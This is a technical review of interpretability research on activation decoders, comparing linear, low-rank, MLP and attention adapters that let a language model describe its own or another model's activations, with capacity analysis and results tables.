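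In one example, Pepper and colleagues used a prompt that didn't name its topic, "Tell me about propagating gradients back through a neural network". All five descriptions mentioned backpropagation or automatic differentiation. The wording was new to the adapter, but the concept may not have been, so the held-out topics are better evidence.

### How a linear map becomes a lookup table

To see why the same adapter might memorise SAE labels, put n training vectors into the columns of a matrix H. Put into the columns of T the soft tokens that would make the decoder write each vector's description. An adapter without a bias stores every pair if

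WH = T

Suppose the columns of H are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Then HᵀH has an inverse, and one solution is

W = T(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ

because WH = T(HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀH = T. The formula works for any T at all, including one that pairs Mount Everest with the description of jazz. In d dimensions at most d vectors can be linearly independent. A bias acts like an extra input that always equals 1, which raises the limit to d + 1, or 4,097 for Llama-3.1-8B.

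A case with d = 2 and no bias shows what this does to new vectors. If the adapter sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the very similar vector (1, 0.1) to (5, 0), its matrix must have the rows (0, 50) and (1, −10). Separating the two similar inputs requires large entries, which also apply to every other input. A third nearby vector, (1, 0.2), therefore lands at (10, −1), far from both targets, regardless of what it should mean.

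Fitting 4,097 pairs exactly doesn't explain a training loss of 0.64, because the two Llama Scope dictionaries hold about forty times as many features. But the decoder only needs a soft token that makes the right description more probable than the alternatives, and a linear map can meet that weaker requirement for many more vectors than it can fit exactly.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied a simplified version of this problem. Each of n random input vectors vᵢ has its own random target uᵢ, and a matrix stores the pair if its output for vᵢ has a larger dot product with uᵢ than with any other target. A d × d matrix can store a number of pairs proportional to d², up to logarithmic factors, but only about d pairs if each output must equal its target exactly. A matrix of rank m can store about m × d pairs under the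 dot-product criterion.

The simplest such matrix adds up one term per pair:

W = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

With vectors of length about 1, input vⱼ scores about 1 with its own target. The other n − 1 terms add noise to every score, with a typical size of √n/d. The largest of n noise values is about √(2 log n) times the typical one, so the right target wins as long as

1 > (√n/d) × √(2 log n), or d² > 2n log n

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that this is the exact limit for the best possible matrix as d grows. The simple sum needs about four times as many entries, d² > 8n log n, because noise also affects the scores of the correct targets, and the lowest of these falls about as far below 1 as the strongest competitor rises above 0. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, showed that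 the best matrix avoids this by bringing every correct score to just above the strongest competitor, with little variation among the correct scores.

For d = 4,096 the limit is about 630,000 pairs, several times the number of features in the two dictionaries combined. The theory is only a rough guide here because it assumes random vectors and a fixed list of targets, whereas a decoder writes free text. It also assumes that every input has a different target, but SAE labels repeat, and Nichani and colleagues warn that capacity may fall to about d in that case.

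Storage capacity also can't fully explain why the rank-64 adapter did better. Giorlandino and colleagues' formula for limited rank gives a rank-64 map a capacity of about 46,000 random pairs, which is still a lot of room for memorising. But the smaller adapter can't treat every direction separately, so storing one arbitrary pair disturbs many others.

### The case for intrinsic dimension

Both collections contain tens of thousands of vectors in the same 4,096 dimensions, so the size of W alone doesn't explain why the full-rank adapter failed on one and succeeded on the other. Pepper and colleagues examined how the vectors spread out using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Topic vectors have more than 90 percent of their variance in about 200 directions, while SAE features vary along nearly all 4,096.

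If topic vectors lay entirely within 200 dimensions, every one of them could be written as h = Pz, where P is a fixed 4,096 × 200 matrix and z holds 200 numbers. Then

Wh = W(Pz) = (WP)z

so W affects the output only through the product WP, which has 4,096 × 200 = 819,200 entries. The other 16 million degrees of freedom make no difference to any topic vector. Exact storage falls from 4,097 pairs to 201. On this account, a full-rank adapter for topic vectors is effectively a medium-sized one, between the rank-64 and rank-256 variants, which were also the best sizes for SAE features.

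The weak point is the remaining variance, up to 10 percent of the total, which is spread over some 3,900 other directions. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that a linear map's capacity doesn't depend on how unevenly its inputs vary, provided they vary at least a little in every direction, because W can amplify the small directions until they match the large ones. A full-rank adapter could therefore build a lookup table for topic vectors from the directions in which they barely differ. Whether it does so depends on training. The gradient for W is the error at the soft token multiplied by hᵀ, which gives a weak signal along directions where h hardly varies, and one pass through the data leaves little time to amplify them. Training is therefore likely to use under a million effective parameters, although the map has the capacity to use more.

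### Ruling out the number of descriptions

Topic vectors also came with about 17 descriptions each, while SAE features had only one label each. Seeing the same content worded in several ways might make an adapter less likely to memorise any one wording. Pepper and colleagues tested this explanation in both directions.

They first trained a full-rank adapter on topic vectors with a single description each, the article title. A gap opened between training and held-out loss, so the adapter was memorising to some extent, but the held-out loss kept falling throughout training. They then used a different SAE at the same layer, made by the company Goodfire, and had a language model write five paraphrases of each label. Even with six labels per feature, the full-rank adapter overfitted, with held-out loss reaching its lowest point about 36 percent of the way through the first pass and then rising.

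By that point the adapter had trained on each feature about twice on average, since one pass contains every feature six times. In the main topic experiment it trained on each vector about 17 times, and the held-out loss didn't rise. Repetition seems to have caused the harm on SAE features, and rewording the labels didn't prevent it. A paraphrase adds no new information about a feature, so if the original label was wrong or vague, its five paraphrases will be too.

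Pepper and colleagues conclude that these experiments isolate intrinsic dimension as the cause, which goes further than the evidence because the two collections also differ in how noisy their labels are. Claude wrote the topic descriptions from the names of well-known subjects, and a second check removed topics whose descriptions disagreed, whereas SAE labels are noisy. When a label has little to do with its vector, an adapter can only get it right by memorising it, so noisy labels would produce the same overfitting in any number of dimensions. Training on SAE features projected onto 200 directions would separate the two explanations. A control task with swapped descriptions would also separate them, because swapped descriptions are equally wrong in both collections. If a full-rank adapter learned them quickly for SAE features and slowly for topic vectors, the geometry of the vectors would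 be responsible.

Pepper and colleagues compare their result with the Tuned Lens, an earlier method that predicts the model's next-token probabilities from a mid-layer activation. The Tuned Lens learns a full affine map for each layer and benefits from it. Pepper and colleagues suggest that free text is a less constrained target than next-token probabilities and leaves more room for overfitting. The supply of data may matter at least as much, because every token of ordinary text gives the Tuned Lens another activation to train on, whereas an SAE has a fixed number of features.

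### Gemma: more features support a larger adapter

Tests on Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT support the idea that the right adapter size depends on the amount of data. The model's activations have 3,584 numbers, and Pepper and colleagues trained the same twelve designs on two SAEs from layer 20, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 131,000.

| Adapter | 16,000 features | 131,000 features |
|---|---|---|
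| Identity | 5.382 | 5.478 |
| Scale only | 5.377 | 5.454 |
| Scalar affine | 1.960 | 2.008 |
| Scalar affine plus rank 4 | 1.976 | 1.932 |
| Scalar affine plus rank 16 | 2.024 | 1.890 |
| Scalar affine plus rank 64 | 2.075 | 1.879 |
| Scalar affine plus rank 256 | 2.156 | 1.947 |
| Rank 4 only | 2.221 | 2.151 |
| Rank 16 only | 2.157 | 1.979 |
| Rank 64 only | 2.144 | 1.896 |
| Rank 256 only | 2.211 | 1.968 |
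| Full-rank affine | 2.327 | 1.986 |

On the smaller SAE, the scalar affine adapter had the lowest held-out loss. The loss rose with every increase in rank on top of it, and the full-rank adapter had the highest loss of all the adapters with a bias. The full-rank adapter overfitted here in the stronger sense that it had a higher held-out loss than the scalar affine adapter, which has only 3,585 parameters. It can store at most 3,585 pairs exactly, which is more than a fifth of the dictionary. On the larger SAE, the adapters ranked in the same order as on Llama, with rank 64 best and full-rank slightly better than scalar affine.

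The adapters rank differently when judged by the accuracy of their descriptions. On 1,000 held-out features of the larger SAE, Pepper and colleagues measured how often texts written to fit a description activated the feature. The scalar affine adapter scored 38.9 percent, full-rank 37.0 and rank 64 32.8, with standard errors of about 1.4 points. The untrained method scored 28.5. The rank-64 adapter, which predicted the labels best, therefore produced the least accurate descriptions of the three. This reversal isn't general, since the low-rank variant beat scalar affine by 69.7 percent to 66.8 in a similar test on Llama-3.3-70B. But it does show that a lower held-out loss doesn't guarantee a better reading, since some of the gain can come from the output prior.

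### Qwen: when the smallest adapter misses the topic

The scalar affine adapter performs much worse on topic vectors, especially with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives retrieval scores for both models, using the best of six scales. Recall@100 is the share of descriptions for which the right topic is among the first 100 results.

| Model and adapter | Recall@1 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, scalar affine | 46.9% | 93.3% |
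| Gemma, scalar affine plus rank 64 | 74.1% | 98.1% |
| Gemma, full-rank | 81.3% | 98.5% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.02% | 3.1% |
| Qwen, scalar affine | 8.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen, scalar affine plus rank 64 | 51.3% | 93.4% |
| Qwen, full-rank | 52.6% | 95.2% |

On Qwen, the scalar affine adapter usually let the decoder rank the correct topic in the top hundred of about 50,000, but it identified the exact topic only once in twelve attempts. The rank-64 and full-rank adapters identified about half of the topics they had never seen, so the activations hold much more than the rough idea of the subject that the scalar affine results alone would suggest. A scalar affine map leaves every direction unchanged, so Qwen's middle layers probably represent topics along directions that its first layer can't process well. Redirecting 64 of them worked nearly as well as using a full matrix.

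This is the study's clearest case of a small adapter understating what a target model represents. It also weakens the argument that an adapter with d + 1 trained parameters in front of a frozen decoder is the safe choice. Such an adapter can add little information of its own, but when an answer is vague, it is hard to tell whether the adapter lost the detail or the activation never contained it.

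The decoder also limits the result. Pepper and colleagues trained full-rank adapters on four Qwen models, pooling topic vectors from the middle half of each model's layers. According to their project page, recall@100 rose from 74.4 percent at 7 billion parameters to 77.2 at 14 billion, 81.4 at 32 billion and 84.8 at 72 billion. These scores are averages over layers at a single scale, so they are lower than those in the table. For comparison, each model was also given the topics' names and described the topics without using those names. These descriptions scored 93.4 percent for the smallest model and about 97.6 from 14 billion parameters upwards, so general knowledge doesn't explain the gains beyond that size.

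The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models have activations of the same width, 5,120, so their adapters are the same size and the improvement between them must come from the models. However, the larger model does better only on average over layers. At each model's single best layer, recall@1 fell from 39.9 percent for the smaller model to 32.3 percent for the larger.

### Rank without nonlinearity

All twelve adapters are linear, so the comparison tests how many directions an adapter can redirect but doesn't show whether an MLP would read more. In Nichani and colleagues' theory, a two-layer network with m hidden units can memorise about m × d pairs using 2 × m × d parameters, so its capacity grows with its parameter count, as a linear map's does. At d = 4,096, an MLP adapter with 8,192 hidden units has an m × d twice as large as the d × d of a full-rank linear map, so it should be able to memorise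 SAE labels at least as easily.

The theory does not cover the possible benefit of an MLP, and neither SAE features nor topic vectors are well suited to revealing it. An SAE feature is a single direction and a topic vector mostly represents one subject, so an adapter trained on them rarely has to interpret a combination such as "bank" with "river". An MLP could help with a model's ordinary activations, which contain many features at once.

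## What the smallest adapter learns, and how it carries over to new data

Pepper and colleagues argue that a scalar affine adapter is too small to learn input-dependent patterns. But most of its improvement from training comes from its bias, which is the same for every activation, so it is unclear how much of its success depends on the activation.

### How much of the gain comes from the bias

Pepper and colleagues credit the bias b with about 85 percent of the improvement over untrained injection. The figure comes from the held-out losses on Llama SAE features. Adding b to a scale-only adapter lowers the loss from 4.543 to 1.787, while the whole improvement, from the identity map to the best adapter, runs from 4.834 to 1.619:

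(4.543 − 1.787) / (4.834 − 1.619) = 2.756 / 3.215 ≈ 0.86

The scale accounts for 0.291 of the total and the rank-64 term for 0.168. By the same calculation, the bias accounts for 80 percent of the gain on Llama topic vectors, 96 percent on the larger Gemma SAE and more than 99 percent on the smaller one.

This arithmetic attributes to b all of the improvement from adding it to α, including any better use of the activation that b makes possible. An adapter with f(h) = b would separate the two effects, but Pepper and colleagues didn't train one. The closest adapter they trained was the rank-4 adapter without the αh term, which had a loss of 2.002. A constant vector is a special case of that adapter, so it would probably do no better. The scalar affine adapter reached 1.787, so using the activation probably lowers the loss by at least 0.2.

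A falling loss is weak evidence that the decoder is reading the activation, because the loss is an average over tokens and the decoder can predict many of them from b alone. If half the tokens in a description are stock phrases and punctuation, and b raises their probability from 1 percent to 80 percent, the average loss falls by half of ln 80, or about 2.2, even though the decoder is no better at predicting the words that carry the meaning. Some of those words are also easy to predict because the decoder is given the correct earlier words during training. After "Event listener and callback", for example, a language model can predict "function" without the activation.

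Retrieval is a harder test to pass without reading the activation. A decoder that ignored its activation would give every topic the same description, which the search could match to only one of the 49,637 topics. With six fixed guesses, it could match at most six. On Llama, the scalar affine adapter trained on topic vectors ranked the right held-out topic first 79.4 percent of the time, taking the best of six scales, so the bias alone can't explain the result.

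### What the bias produces on its own

Pepper and colleagues used a zero vector to isolate the bias in adapters trained on different data, and recorded the decoder's most probable description.

| Model and training data | Description of the zero vector |
|---|---|
| Llama-8B, Llama Scope features | "references to specific locations and their characteristics" |
| Llama-8B, Goodfire features | "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives" |
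| Llama-8B, topic vectors | "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin" |
| Qwen-7B, topic vectors | "the 1960s British rock band that pioneered psychedelic rock" |
| Qwen-14B, topic vectors | "the 1976 outbreak of the Ebola virus in Zaire" |

The adapters trained on SAE features give vague categories, as many SAE labels do, while those trained on topics give specific subjects, and the most common subjects differ between adapters. With random sampling, Llama-8B tended towards Russian culture, Qwen-7B towards music, and Qwen-14B towards science and history. Detail in a description is therefore not evidence that the decoder got it from the activation, though a user who saw the description of Tchaikovsky would naturally assume that the vector was related to him.

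In a second experiment, Pepper and colleagues varied the balance between b and the activation. They converted the Goodfire labels to capital letters, trained a scalar affine adapter on them, and then multiplied the input vectors by six scales. The soft token is mostly b at a low scale and mostly αh at a high one. The last column shows how often a text written to fit a description activated the feature.

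| Scale | Descriptions in capitals | Texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

For 63 percent of features, the capitals disappeared between scales 2.1 and 3.4. The odd format reduced accuracy only slightly. With the best of six scales, this adapter scored 60.7 percent and an ordinary one scored 61.8 percent, with standard errors of 1.3 points.

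Pepper and colleagues conclude that the bias supplies the format and the activation supplies the meaning. The capitals clearly come from the bias, but the meaning comes less cleanly from the activation. For the feature for event handlers in code, the description changed with the activation's scale. At scale 0.5, the decoder described the assistant explaining a new concept, which is a typical Goodfire label with no particular connection to event handlers. At 1.3 and 2.1, it described event handling and callbacks. At 5.5, where the activation was strongest, it defined an English preposition.

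The drop in accuracy at high scales suggests that the decoder needs b to read h. Some of the 85 percent must therefore come from b making h readable, so the full figure overstates how much the system succeeds without reading h.

### What a fixed vector can teach a frozen model

A scalar affine adapter can't learn input-dependent patterns on its own. But its bias b is a soft prompt for a frozen model with billions of parameters, and a fixed prompt can make such a model treat different inputs differently.

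Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed this with BERT. To get BERT to complete facts such as a person's birthplace, they trained a few soft tokens for each type of fact and left BERT's weights frozen. Five soft tokens contain 3,840 numbers, slightly fewer than a scalar affine adapter for Llama-8B. These tokens raised accuracy on facts that were not in the training data from 31.1 percent with handwritten prompts to 47.6 percent.

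Some of that gain came from patterns in the training facts. A word-counting classifier, trained on the same facts with no language model, got 24.6 percent right. It learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. When Zhong and colleagues trained soft tokens for networks with random weights, which contain no facts, the networks still gave some correct answers. Although the soft tokens were the same for every person or organisation, training them led the network to favour common answers and use links between names and answers.

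The pretrained model can supply the capacity for such learning, as it did when Li and colleagues trained a prefix for GPT-2 on random word tags. A prefix they trained to label named entities scored 93.81 percent on the pretrained model but 15.91 percent on a model with random weights, the same score as always giving the most common label. Their prefix was 200 soft tokens long, so a single bias vector should be able to teach much less.

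A single vector can still have a large effect if the model already has the relevant ability. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers injected a concept, such as bread, into the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They then trained one constant vector on 400 concepts and added it to the output of an MLP block. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points without causing any false alarms. It also helped when they injected the concept at a later layer than the vector. The researchers concluded that the vector mainly amplified an ability the model already had and made the model more willing to report what it detected.

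A model can't learn some tasks unless its weights change. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), trained soft prefixes consistently improved a network's predictions, but they couldn't turn a network pretrained on coins of every possible bias into an optimal predictor for a mixture of two coins.

For activation decoders, this makes memorised pairs the smallest concern with a scalar affine adapter. A more likely failure is that b prompts the decoder to name something famous that loosely fits the activation, or to add claims of its own. In an example on Pepper and colleagues' project page, an affine adapter's description of a held-out topic calls Chuuk Lagoon "the site of the largest naval battle in history", a title historians usually give to the Battle of Leyte Gulf. The claim about the battle looks like the frozen model's addition, whatever the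 activation contained about the lagoon.

### Descriptions that beat their training labels

Pepper and colleagues found that an adapter's descriptions of new features can be better than the existing labels for those features, which suggests that the adapter does more than imitate its training labels. On Llama-3.3-70B, texts written from the scalar affine adapter's descriptions activated the right feature 71.4 percent of the time. The rate was 54.8 percent for the existing labels, 63.4 percent with five paraphrases of each label to choose from, and 49.1 percent for untrained injection.

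Each method had six attempts per feature, and these scores keep only the highest of the six, so they partly reflect luck. Pepper and colleagues later corrected for this by choosing the best description on one set of texts and scoring it again on a new set. With this correction, the scalar affine adapter scored 66.8 percent, still above the labels' uncorrected 63.4 percent.

Pepper and colleagues compare the adapter to a regression line, which can be closer to the truth than the noisy points used to fit it. A labelling model sees only a few passages for each feature and may misjudge them. The adapter learns from the labels of tens of thousands of features, so random errors tend to cancel out. For 87 of 3,243 held-out Llama Scope features and 30 of 4,541 Goodfire features, none of the texts written from the feature's label or its paraphrases activated the feature, but all ten written from one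 of the adapter's descriptions did. These are the most extreme cases, and neither lookup nor an output prior explains them well.

The adapter's advantage depends on the labels and on the test. In the uncorrected scores on Llama-8B, the scalar affine adapter beat the paraphrased labels 49.2 percent to 44.7 on Llama Scope features. On Goodfire features, where the labels seem to be better, it led by only 62.8 percent to 62.2. On Gemma, the paraphrased labels were slightly ahead, 43.2 percent to 42.5.

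The labels also did slightly better on detection scoring, in which a language model uses the description to pick out passages that activate the feature. They scored 0.821 out of 1 on Llama Scope, and the best trained adapter scored 0.814. Detection scoring favors broad descriptions. For one of the 70B model's features, a description about technical explanations of how software works scored 0.80, but none of the texts written from it activated the feature. For each of two adapters, Pepper and colleagues examined the 20 features on which the two tests disagreed most. In 17 of the 20, the description that did best on detection came from a lower scale, where the bias has more influence. A good detection score may therefore depend more on the output prior than a good score on newly written texts does.

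### From topics to features and back

An adapter that has learned patterns specific to its training dataset should do badly on another, so transfer is a useful check on what it has learned. Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on topic vectors, then used them to describe SAE features, which were not in the training data. The table gives the corrected scores, again as the percentage of texts that activated the feature.

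| Adapter trained on topics | Llama, Llama Scope features | Llama, Goodfire features | Gemma, Gemma Scope features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar affine | 39.3 | 47.0 | 17.1 |
| Scalar affine plus rank 64 | – | – | 26.1 |
| Full-rank affine | 22.1 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Untrained injection | 30.1 | 36.4 | 28.5 |

On Llama, the scalar affine adapter beat untrained injection by 9 to 11 points, while the full-rank adapter did worse than untrained injection. The full-rank adapter did better than the scalar affine adapter on topics, so its extra capacity helped on the data it was trained on and hurt on other data.

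The full-rank adapter need not have memorised topics to produce this result. Topic vectors vary little along most directions, so a full matrix trained on them learns little about how to map those directions, which SAE features do use. It may therefore map topics well but distort vectors that point in new directions. A scalar affine adapter preserves those directions.

Pepper and colleagues' scores for this test don't support their statement that the advantage of scalar affine adapters in transfer replicates on Gemma. The scalar affine and full-rank adapters scored 0.6 points apart, which is well within the noise. The low-rank variant beat both by about 9 points, and all three did worse than untrained injection. The explanation based on unused directions doesn't fit Gemma either, because the scalar affine adapter preserves them there too. Gemma may need some redirection between its middle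 layers and its input, which would also explain why the scalar affine adapter did so much worse on Gemma's topic vectors.

In the other direction, from SAE features to topics, the smallest adapter scores highest on both models. Each score is the retrieval rate for the right topic at the best of six scales.

| Model and training data | Adapter | Recall@1 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Llama Scope | Scalar affine | 8.7% | 44.6% |
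| Llama, Llama Scope | Scalar affine plus low rank | 0.8% | 13.4% |
| Llama, Goodfire | Scalar affine | 8.4% | 42.9% |
| Llama, Goodfire | Scalar affine plus low rank | 2.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama, none | Untrained injection | 1.3% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, Gemma Scope | Scalar affine | 3.2% | 46.5% |
| Gemma, Gemma Scope | Scalar affine plus rank 64 | 0.3% | 14.7% |
| Gemma, Gemma Scope | Full-rank affine | 0.4% | 17.7% |

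The low-rank adapter trained on Llama Scope did worse than untrained injection, although it had predicted the labels of held-out features better than the scalar affine adapter. Some of what it learned evidently applied only to SAE features. Even the scalar affine adapter reached only 8.7 percent, compared with 79.4 percent for the same design trained on topics. These two scalar affine adapters differ only in α and b, and the experimenters varied the scale anyway, so most of the gap must come from b. If the bias prompts the decoder for vague categories, the exact topic is lost even when the activation contains it.

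Transfer between layers works much better. Using Llama Scope's SAEs for all 32 layers, Pepper and colleagues compared adapters trained for a single layer with one scalar affine adapter trained on all the layers together. The shared adapter scored 65.7 percent, the separate ones averaged 64.7, and untrained injection scored 41.0. The shared adapter received no information about which layer a vector came from. If b translated one particular layer's vectors into the decoder's input, a single b shouldn't work this well for all 32. The result better fits the idea that b acts as an instruction to the decoder, though the shared adapter also had far more training data.

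### Finding an unspoken step in the model's reasoning

Pepper and colleagues tested adapters on a model's ordinary activations using questions that require an intermediate step. For example, Llama-8B completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens" without mentioning Plato, the bridge entity that links the two facts.

The questions came from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), which supplies 45,595 questions of 52 types. Pepper and colleagues kept the 5,546 that Llama-8B answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, if it could also name the bridge entity when asked. They sampled 500 of these and decoded activations from every layer at about 20 token positions per question.

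| Method | Questions in which it found the bridge entity |
|---|---|
| Scalar affine adapter trained on topics | 91.0% |
| Linear probes | 85.6% |
| Scalar affine adapter trained on SAE features | 66.4% |
| Untrained injection | 56.4% |

A decoder gets credit for a question if any one of its 6,400 descriptions contains the entity's name or an alias. It produces 10 samples at each combination of 32 layers and 20 positions, for a total of 3.2 million descriptions across the test. If each description had an independent 1 in 7,700 chance of naming the entity, a decoder would succeed on 56 percent of the questions. A 1 in 2,700 chance would raise that to 91 percent.

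The rate per description is therefore more informative. On questions where both methods found the entity, 4.26 percent of the trained adapter's descriptions named it, compared with 0.38 percent for untrained injection. That is about one in 24 descriptions, compared with one in 270. Training on SAE features raised the rate much less, from 0.43 to 0.71 percent. The resulting adapter often just described the current input token, which is what many SAE features represent.

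The position of the successes is also evidence against chance. On their project page, Pepper and colleagues trace a question about the birthplace of the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair*. Over the first six tokens, ending with "Twenty", none of the trained adapter's 1,920 descriptions named Pablo Neruda. At the end of "Poems", nine out of ten named him at layers 6 and 7. Untrained injection never exceeded three out of ten anywhere in the question. Since b was the same at every position, the trained system was responding to something in the activations.

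The decoder may have been responding to the title and supplying Neruda from memory, as in the *Pride and Prejudice* example. It is the same Llama model, and Pepper and colleagues had kept only questions for which that model could name the author when asked. The linear probes are some evidence that the entity is in the activations, since a probe has no facts except those from its training. But a probe doesn't write descriptions, so its score isn't directly comparable with the decoders' scores.

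Finding the entity also doesn't show that the target model used it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) applied untrained Patchscopes to similar questions and compared those a model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts. On Llama 3 8B, the method found the bridge entity in 46 percent of each group. The entity first appeared around layer 9 on average when the answer was right and around layer 12 when it was wrong, so when it appears may matter more than whether it appears.

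Biran and colleagues tested that idea by copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model more layers to finish in. With the best choice of layers, this corrected up to 66 percent of the wrong answers. They had also removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, if the model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono, they dropped the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Pepper and colleagues' filters don't exclude such cases, so the target model may have answered some of their 500 questions without using the bridge entity that the adapter reported.

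## MLP and attention adapters combined with a partly trained decoder

MLP and attention adapters were first used to connect language models to images. LLaVA, a 2023 model that answers questions about pictures, used a single linear layer to turn an image encoder's output into soft tokens. LLaVA-1.5 replaced that layer with a two-layer MLP later the same year. BLIP-2 used its Q-Former for the same purpose. These adapters translate between two networks that learned their representations separately. An activation decoder needs the same kind of translation when it reads activations from a model other than its own.

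### The case for a nonlinear adapter

Pepper and colleagues' adapters had an easier task, because the same model produced the activation and read it through a single slot. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes UAV, a system in which one model can produce the activation and a different one can read it. By default, the target model that produces it is Llama-3.1-8B, and the decoder that reads it is Qwen3-4B. The adapter turns the activation's 4,096 numbers into 64 slots of 2,560 numbers each, the size of the decoder's embeddings, for a total of 163,840.

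A scalar affine adapter can't do this, since αh has the wrong length. An affine adapter with a separate matrix for each soft token can:

zᵢ = Wᵢh + bᵢ, for i = 1 … 64

Together the matrices have 671 million entries. So neither the change of width nor the number of soft tokens requires a nonlinear adapter.

A better argument for an MLP adapter is that it can remove interference between features before the soft tokens reach the decoder. SAEs find many more features than an activation has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and measuring one picks up traces of others. Suppose a measurement of "river" gives 1 when a text mentions a river and 0.2 when it mentions only a bank. A linear adapter scales the 0.2 by the same factor as the 1 and passes it on, along with similar errors from other features. An MLP can subtract 0.3 and set negative results to zero, which removes the error and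 keeps most of the signal. A frozen decoder could do some of this cleaning itself, but its early layers learned to process word embeddings and may handle a noisy mixture poorly.

Some pairs of models also seem too different for a linear map. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) fitted linear maps from several models' activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B. They checked whether each mapped activation was closest to the Llama activation for the same text, out of 4,096 candidates. Every model scored either at least 90 percent or at most 5 percent. An MLP would have the most room to improve on a linear map for the low-scoring models, but Kim and colleagues left those out of their main study.

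### Reconstructing the text, then answering questions

UAV's MLP adapter computes

- z = GELU(W₁ LN(h) + b₁)
- z′ = GELU(W₂ z + b₂), an optional bottleneck
- y = W₃ z′ + b₃

and cuts y into n soft tokens. Without the bottleneck, W₃ acts on z directly. The last step is linear, so with a bottleneck of 1,024 units, all 64 soft tokens are linear functions of the same 1,024 numbers.

In the attention adapter, each learned query q collects a weighted sum of the eight slots c₁ … c₈ made from the activation:

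Σⱼ aⱼVcⱼ, where aⱼ = softmax over j of (q · Kcⱼ / √d)

K and V are trained matrices, and d here is the width of each attention head. The weights aⱼ depend on the activation, which makes the sum nonlinear. A small feed-forward network then processes each result. The default version repeats the block twice and has 241 million parameters.

Training has two stages. In the first, the decoder stays frozen and the adapter learns to make it reproduce the target model's input text. The dataset contains 469,309 texts, including Wikipedia openings, news, tweets, scientific abstracts and requests to chatbots. Nearly all the texts are at most 64 tokens long, and about 357,000 of the total are used for training.

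The second stage trains the adapter further, together with a LoRA on the decoder, on about 951,000 question–answer pairs. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters wrote the pairs from the texts. Questions about Wikipedia passages ask for one fact and refer to the subject only as "this person" or "this place", so that the wording doesn't reveal the answer. The other questions ask about things such as tone and topic, or ask for a one-sentence summary. The decoder receives the question and the soft tokens, but never the text. Skipping the first stage made the answers worse.

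The answers all come from the target model's input text, so UAV learns to recover information from that text. Its scores provide little evidence about what the target inferred beyond it.

### Larger adapters, similar losses

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares eight MLP configurations and four attention adapters. In the table, a block is one round of attention. BERTScore uses another language model's word representations to measure how similar in meaning an answer is to the reference answer.

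| Adapter | Adapter parameters | LoRA parameters | Held-out loss | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, bottleneck 1,024 | 195M | 132.1M | 1.680 | 0.345 |
| MLP, bottleneck 2,048 | 367M | 132.1M | 1.682 | 0.352 |
| MLP, bottleneck 3,072 | 540M | 132.1M | 1.688 | 0.350 |
| MLP, no bottleneck | 860M | 132.1M | 1.674 | 0.353 |
| MLP, 8 soft tokens | 99.7M | 132.1M | 1.683 | 0.354 |
| MLP, 16 soft tokens | 162.6M | 132.1M | 1.692 | 0.352 |
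| MLP, 64 soft tokens | 540M | 132.1M | 1.688 | 0.350 |
| MLP, 128 soft tokens | 1,044M | 132.1M | 1.741 | 0.341 |
| Attention, 1 block, 8 slots | 162.8M | 33.0M | 1.682 | 0.351 |
| Attention, 4 blocks, 8 slots | 398.8M | 33.0M | 1.686 | 0.352 |
| Attention, 4 blocks, 16 slots | 482.7M | 33.0M | 1.676 | 0.357 |
| Attention, 2 blocks, 8 slots | 241.4M | 132.1M | 1.639 | 0.369 |

Larger MLPs did not consistently do better. The largest did worst, and the smallest had a loss within 0.01 of the best, which is almost nine times as large. Seed noise alone probably doesn't explain differences of 0.01, since five training runs of UAV on about half the questions, with different random seeds, had a standard deviation of only 0.0012.

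The rows for a bottleneck of 3,072 and for 64 soft tokens agree in every number, so they almost certainly describe the same run. This conflicts with the paper's note that all the runs varying the number of soft tokens had no bottleneck. The parameter counts suggest that the note is wrong. With 5,120 hidden units, a bottleneck of 3,072 and eight soft tokens, the weights number

4,096 × 5,120 + 5,120 × 3,072 + 3,072 × 8 × 2,560 ≈ 99.6 million

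which matches the table once the biases are added. Without the bottleneck there would be 126 million. The counts for 16 and 128 soft tokens fit a bottleneck of 3,072 as well. The 128-token adapter therefore had to produce 327,680 outputs from 3,072 numbers, and its poor result may not apply to an adapter without that restriction.

The no-bottleneck MLP has the lowest loss of the eight, and the UAV researchers suggest that a bottleneck discards useful information. But their training details list one MLP run, apparently this one, with learning rates five times those of most other runs in its group, which could account for a lead of 0.006.

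### Does the decoder's capacity matter more?

The best of the four attention adapters has a LoRA of rank 64, while the other three have rank 16. It also has fewer parameters than two of the others. The UAV paper concludes that once an adapter has aligned the activation with the decoder's input, adapting the decoder matters more than enlarging the adapter.

The comparison can't support this, because other things changed along with the LoRA's rank. The best adapter has two blocks, while the others have one or four, and it has half as many slots as the widest adapter. Its second-stage learning rate was also a sixth of the rate for the other three.

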